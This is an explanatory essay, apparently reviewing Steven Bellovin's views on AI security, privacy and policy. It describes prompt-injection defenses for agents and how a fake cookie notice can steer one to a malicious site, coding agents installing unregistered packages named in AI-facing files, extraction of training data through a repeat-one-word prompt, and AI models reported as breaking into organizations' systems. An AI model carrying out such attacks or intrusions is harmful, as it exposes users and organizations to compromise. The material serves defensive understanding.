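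Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the planning model cannot see where the buttons are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes branches for everything it expects, such as a cookie notice. This design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan, but could still show the agent a fake cookie notice, so that it followed a planned step to a malicious site.

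*ATrust* (2026) tries to limit the loss of performance by adjusting which data an agent may trust as it works. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, it cut successful attacks from 50.19 to 3.61 percent and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.67 percent. Bellovin's statement that there is no simple fix still holds, although there are more options than his chapter suggests.

### Installing packages that nobody had registered

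Researchers at an Israeli startup showed in 2026 that an agent can go wrong by following honest instructions. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report of their work. They scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. Many of these sites offered text files written for AI systems, and 120 of the files named software packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

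Anyone could therefore claim the names. The researchers registered a handful and supplied packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server. A few dozen more followed, at startups as well as large firms. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The researchers could not calculate a failure rate because they could not count the agents that read the files and installed nothing.

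This differs from prompt injection because whoever wrote the instruction may have meant no harm. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says in remarks quoted below Schneier's post that the danger comes later, when someone else claims an abandoned name. A filter that looks for malicious commands would find none. Asking a person to confirm might not help either because, Hertz says, the people supervising agents also trust a vendor's documentation.

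CaMeL's separation would not be enough if the plan was to install whatever package the documentation named, because the attacker would only have to supply the package. A company could prevent this by letting its agents install only packages it has already approved.

### Walls, doors and compromised parts

In his retirement talk, Bellovin described security in terms of walls and doors. Walls separate the parts of a system, and doors let information pass between them under control. For example, an operating system keeps its core separate from ordinary programs, which must request services through defined calls. He thought his field used to be pretty good at walls, which had since become leakier, but was "lousy at doors". The policy about what to let through is often wrong, because a complex system needs a complex policy. The talk's slides do not discuss AI agents, so applying the idea to them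 is an inference rather than Bellovin's own argument.

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Several of the remaining problems involve the actions that the agent is allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. If the sandbox permits email, an injected command can still send out secrets in a plausible message. Sending email therefore needs a policy that considers what data the message contains and where the data came from.

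Bellovin also advised designers to assume that an attacker can compromise any component. For an agent, the obvious component to distrust is the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permission limits under this assumption. After the agent's first legitimate action, the test inserts the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so only the limits can stop it. In 14 cases they could not, because the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. For instance, an agent that pays bills must be able to make payments, so its owner would also need to restrict the amounts or the recipients.

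Bellovin wanted systems that fail gradually when a defense breaks. He suggested encrypting each customer's credit card number with that customer's password, so that anyone who steals the database has to guess the passwords one by one. An agent's owner can similarly limit the damage by giving the agent a separate card with a low limit, or by letting it move emails to the trash but not empty the trash. The trash restriction would have made a mistake like the one in Yue's mailbox easy to reverse.

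Heyneman's agent made a promise in a message and never paid anything, so a low card limit would not have helped him. Someone would have had to read the message before it went out. Such checks work only if people read carefully, and a user who has approved fifty harmless messages may skim the next one. In the talk, Bellovin blamed many security failures on designs that ignore how people behave, and noted that "there have been no new releases of H. sapiens lately". An agent that asks only before it spends money, makes a commitment or deletes something will give its user fewer requests to read.

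## Private data, law and public policy

Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of web text, some of it about private individuals, so a chatbot may contain personal details about people who never use an AI agent. Bellovin calls this the biggest privacy issue with AI, and one that people can do little about. He thinks the original wrong came earlier, when somebody collected the data.

### Getting data out of a trained model

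Bellovin thinks generative AI makes obscure facts easier to find, because training condenses all the material and drops the duplicates. In theory, anyone can find the same facts with a good search engine, but they rarely appear in the first pages of results unless the query includes the right terms.

Bellovin exaggerates when he writes that private information used in training is now available to everyone who uses the system. Training slightly changes parameters that all the pages share, rather than storing each page. A phone number that appears once usually has little effect on them, but the model may reproduce word for word a passage that appears many times. This may be why the early ChatGPT got Bellovin's biography wrong.

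Language models do reproduce some private details, however. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of text samples with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They picked out 1,800 that looked like copies of training text and confirmed that 604 were verbatim. One of these included a person's name, email address, phone number and street address.

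Someone who finds such details can ask a website to take down the page, but this does nothing to models that companies have already trained on it. Bellovin says that people can't easily ask for deletion from the model either, because training doesn't work that way. A database keeps each person's record in its own row, which an administrator can delete. In a model, every parameter reflects a great many documents. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and x the record to remove, a deletion procedure U should give the same kind of model as training without x:

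U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D ∖ {x})

The sure way to achieve this is to retrain the model without x. Rescorla (2026) says in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that training a model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so no company will do it for one person's phone number. A company could collect many requests and leave those records out of its next model, but the old model would still contain them.

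Researchers have looked for methods that take less computing, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models treated with methods designed to keep them otherwise useful retained, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits, a common way of shrinking a model, the figure rose to 83 percent, which showed that most of the information had remained in the models.

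The remaining option is to suppress output about a person. Bellovin doubts that this works, because it depends on guardrails. A 2023 experiment on ChatGPT supports his doubt. When Milad Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct copied passages for about $200, though ChatGPT seldom revealed such passages in normal conversation. A separate filter that blocks a name is harder to bypass with a prompt, but it also affects everyone else with that name, and a user may be able to describe the person without naming them.

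### What happens to a chat

People have more control over what they type. Bellovin advises them to refuse when a site or app asks to share their information with an AI, and to assume that anything they tell a chatbot will become part of the model. As a warning, he cites Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that added its conversations to its training data. Some users thought it was funny to feed it hateful remarks. Tay repeated them to other people, and Microsoft withdrew it.

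Today's chatbots don't usually learn in this way during a conversation. If a chatbot mentions an allergy that a user told it about last week, the software has normally saved a note, which the user can delete, and added it to the model's input. Training on chats is a separate step that changes the model's parameters, and deleting a chat afterwards does not undo it. Bellovin treats saved notes and training together when he says that using chats as training data can give a system helpful context for later questions.

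Whether a company trains on a chat depends on the account and its settings. In the months before the book appeared, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, but by default it did not train on business customers' data. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users with personal accounts whether it could train on their chats. It kept the chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Once human reviewers had seen a Gemini chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

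Bellovin's assumption was therefore too pessimistic for people who had opted out and for most business customers, but reasonable for anyone who had never looked at the settings. He would also warn against relying on the policies themselves. In his chapter on privacy, he explains that a US company can get into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission for lying about its practices, but that in much of the country it has no duty to protect privacy. Many policies are so broad that a company can change what it does without breaking them. Hardly anyone reads them, and he notes that even the Chief Justice of the United States does not.

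Opting out of training also doesn't delete the stored copy. Bellovin points out that some services show people's data to human reviewers to check the accuracy of responses. Elsewhere in the book he describes how such access can go wrong. The maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner gave volunteers test units with cameras, and contractors labeled the pictures to teach the machines to recognize objects. One unit photographed a woman on the toilet, and a contractor shared the image on Facebook.

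Courts can demand stored chats as well. Bellovin mentions lawsuits in which copyright owners sought them as evidence. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

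His advice is therefore more useful as a guide to what to type than as a description of how companies train their models. He tells readers to consider their threat model before they send anything sensitive. A leaked request for a soup recipe does little harm, but a leaked question from an immigrant about a visa problem could do a great deal. Bellovin notes in the preface that some government agencies buy data from private firms.

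### Models on the user's own device

Bellovin considers on-device processing the most private way to use AI. The user downloads the model to a phone or computer, and no sensitive data leaves the device. No company then holds a chat log that it could review or a court could demand, although a court could still demand the device. He also mentions services that protect data with cryptography and secure cloud processing, but he is unsure whether they can make enough money to survive.

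However, these models are smaller and less capable. Rescorla reports that the least demanding models can run on an ordinary laptop, while the most capable ones are all closed, meaning customers can use them only on computers the provider controls. The best downloadable models have usually been six months to a year behind them. State-of-the-art models also need far more computing power than a phone has, so running one "locally" would more likely mean using a data center under the customer's control.

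Rescorla agrees that local models greatly reduce the risk to user data, but he gives an example in which they don't protect the person the data describes. A doctor uses software that records a patient's visit and writes a transcript for the medical record. Even if the transcription company runs the model itself, that company and the supplier of the records system still receive the patient's data. The patient has no contract with the transcription company and may not know it exists. A local model protects its user best when the user owns both the device and the data, for example when someone summarizes their own medical letters on a laptop. If the model can search the web, the search terms still leave the device.

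### Electricity, jobs and copyright

Bellovin says much less about AI policy than about privacy. In the book he lists several systemic risks: rising electricity prices, water shortages near giant data centers, the loss of entry-level jobs, and higher prices for memory chips, which make PCs more expensive. He says most people can do nothing about these except contact their legislators. He gives no figures, proposes no law, and doesn't indicate how serious he thinks each problem is.

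A reporter asked Bellovin how copyright law affects security work such as independent red teaming, in which outsiders attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. In the slides of his 2024 retirement talk, he recalls that he declined to discuss copyright and AI. Even after years of studying law, he had thought the answer was obvious until he watched lawyers argue about it online and realized that the issues were very subtle.

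In the same talk, he complains that policy-makers too often fail to see that they need technical advice. One example is online voting, which almost every computer scientist who has studied it considers a bad idea. He also regrets that Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, although another agency had recently revived some of the office's work.

### The Michigan bill

An October 2025 post on Bellovin's *SMBlog*, which concerns technology in general and not AI, shows what can happen without such advice. A bill in the Michigan legislature, H.B. 4938, would forbid websites to distribute what its sponsors regard as pornography to anyone in the state. Because people can easily disguise their location, it would also ban the sale of "circumvention tools" and require Internet providers to monitor for and block them. The definition covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which send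 a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer, so that it appears to websites to come from that computer's location instead of the user's.

Bellovin objects that VPNs have other purposes. Engineers designed them to protect traffic and to extend company networks beyond the firewall. He described a way to build one in 1990, and the IETF published VPN standards in 1998, when there were no content restrictions to evade. Businesses depend on VPNs, and Internet providers use them to manage their own equipment. He concludes that the bill might make it illegal to run an Internet provider securely in Michigan.

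The bill's supporters could reply that it covers only tools "designed to bypass" filters, which would exclude a company's VPN. Bellovin notes how much depends on those words. But a narrow reading would not help an Internet provider, which sees only encrypted traffic and cannot tell an employee reading company email from someone watching pornography. VPNs are also hard to find. A provider can recognize some by their standard port and protocol numbers, but nobody has to use these. The provider would have to inspect all traffic in detail, which Bellovin calls hideously expensive and trivial to bypass.

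Another part of the bill applies to every website that a person in Michigan can reach, which is nearly all of them. Each site would have to filter its content for all users and send an annual report to the Michigan state police. Bellovin questions whether the police could read all the reports, since the bill doesn't seem to require them to be in English.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In January 2025 Bellovin defended the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought technical experts into government and investigated major security failures. Its members came from both government and the private sector, and it was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. In the slide deck *A Cyber NTSB*, Bellovin credits such investigations with making flying much safer by identifying root causes and contributing factors.

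The board completed three reviews, according to Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). The most significant dealt with China's 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented it and criticized the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all employees to put security first. The board was investigating another Chinese operation, the Salt Typhoon intrusion into US telephone companies, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) removed the members of all its advisory boards at once, including the AI Safety and Security Board. Bellovin's post does not mention the AI board.

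Bellovin called the dismissals dangerous and purely political, and predicted that the new committees would tell DHS what President Trump wanted to hear. He had worked with two other DHS committees under Presidents Bush and Obama, but knew the review board only from outside. He recalled that on one of the two committees, a colleague wrote "liberal Democrat" on a voluntary form about political affiliation, and the department did not exclude him. On the other, a distinguished expert missed meetings because his security clearance had lapsed, and the Obama White House refused to make an exception for him.

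Bellovin's prediction about the board was still untested eight months later. In May 2025 four senators urged DHS to re-establish the board, in a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office published as *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). Greene reports that by September the administration had kept the executive order that created the board but had appointed no members.

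Bellovin also saw faults in the original design, although he and Adam Shostack had both long argued for such a board. Shostack, in *Thoughts on the Executive Order*, called its creation a good first step that needed further action. Bellovin's main objection is that the board belonged to DHS. The NTSB can criticize aviation rules because it is separate from the agency that regulates aviation, and he thinks the review board needs the same freedom. The Atlantic Council's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended keeping the board in DHS, because it had benefited from being there, and considering independence later.

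Greene's experience supports Bellovin's view. Greene led the team that drafted the executive order and later served on the board, and he calls the board's lack of independence perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. During Salt Typhoon, companies feared that the DHS agency helping them respond to the attack would pass what they told it to the board. Some felt safer talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies.

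### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Scientists proposed a similar way of learning from AI failures in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Several AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The letter had 420 signatories on 13 October 2026, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bellovin was not among them, but that doesn't show what he thinks of the proposal, and he may never have seen it.

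The signatories want organizations to contain any model capable of cyberattacks, at first by disconnecting it from the Internet. They also call for an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. Organizations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

The review board studied a few incidents in depth, and only after they had happened. The letter also calls for prevention, and for reports of every security incident in which containment fails. These reports would reveal patterns that a few investigations might miss. But the letter does not call for investigators, and companies may leave the most embarrassing causes out of their own reports. In the Microsoft case, the board uncovered errors that nobody had disclosed.

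The signatories think the incidents may have happened because the models behaved unpredictably or because companies neglected standard security practice, and they call for work on both problems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and mainly blames engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An investigator could examine both explanations in each case, as Bellovin does with the buffer overflow in his obituary of Neumann.

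Neither the board nor the proposed body can readily make companies cooperate. The board could not compel anyone to provide information, and Greene wants it to have a limited power to do so. Six large technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety a month before the letter, but Reuters notes it was voluntary and had no formal enforcement mechanism. The letter says organizations must report containment failures, but not who would punish a company that hid one.
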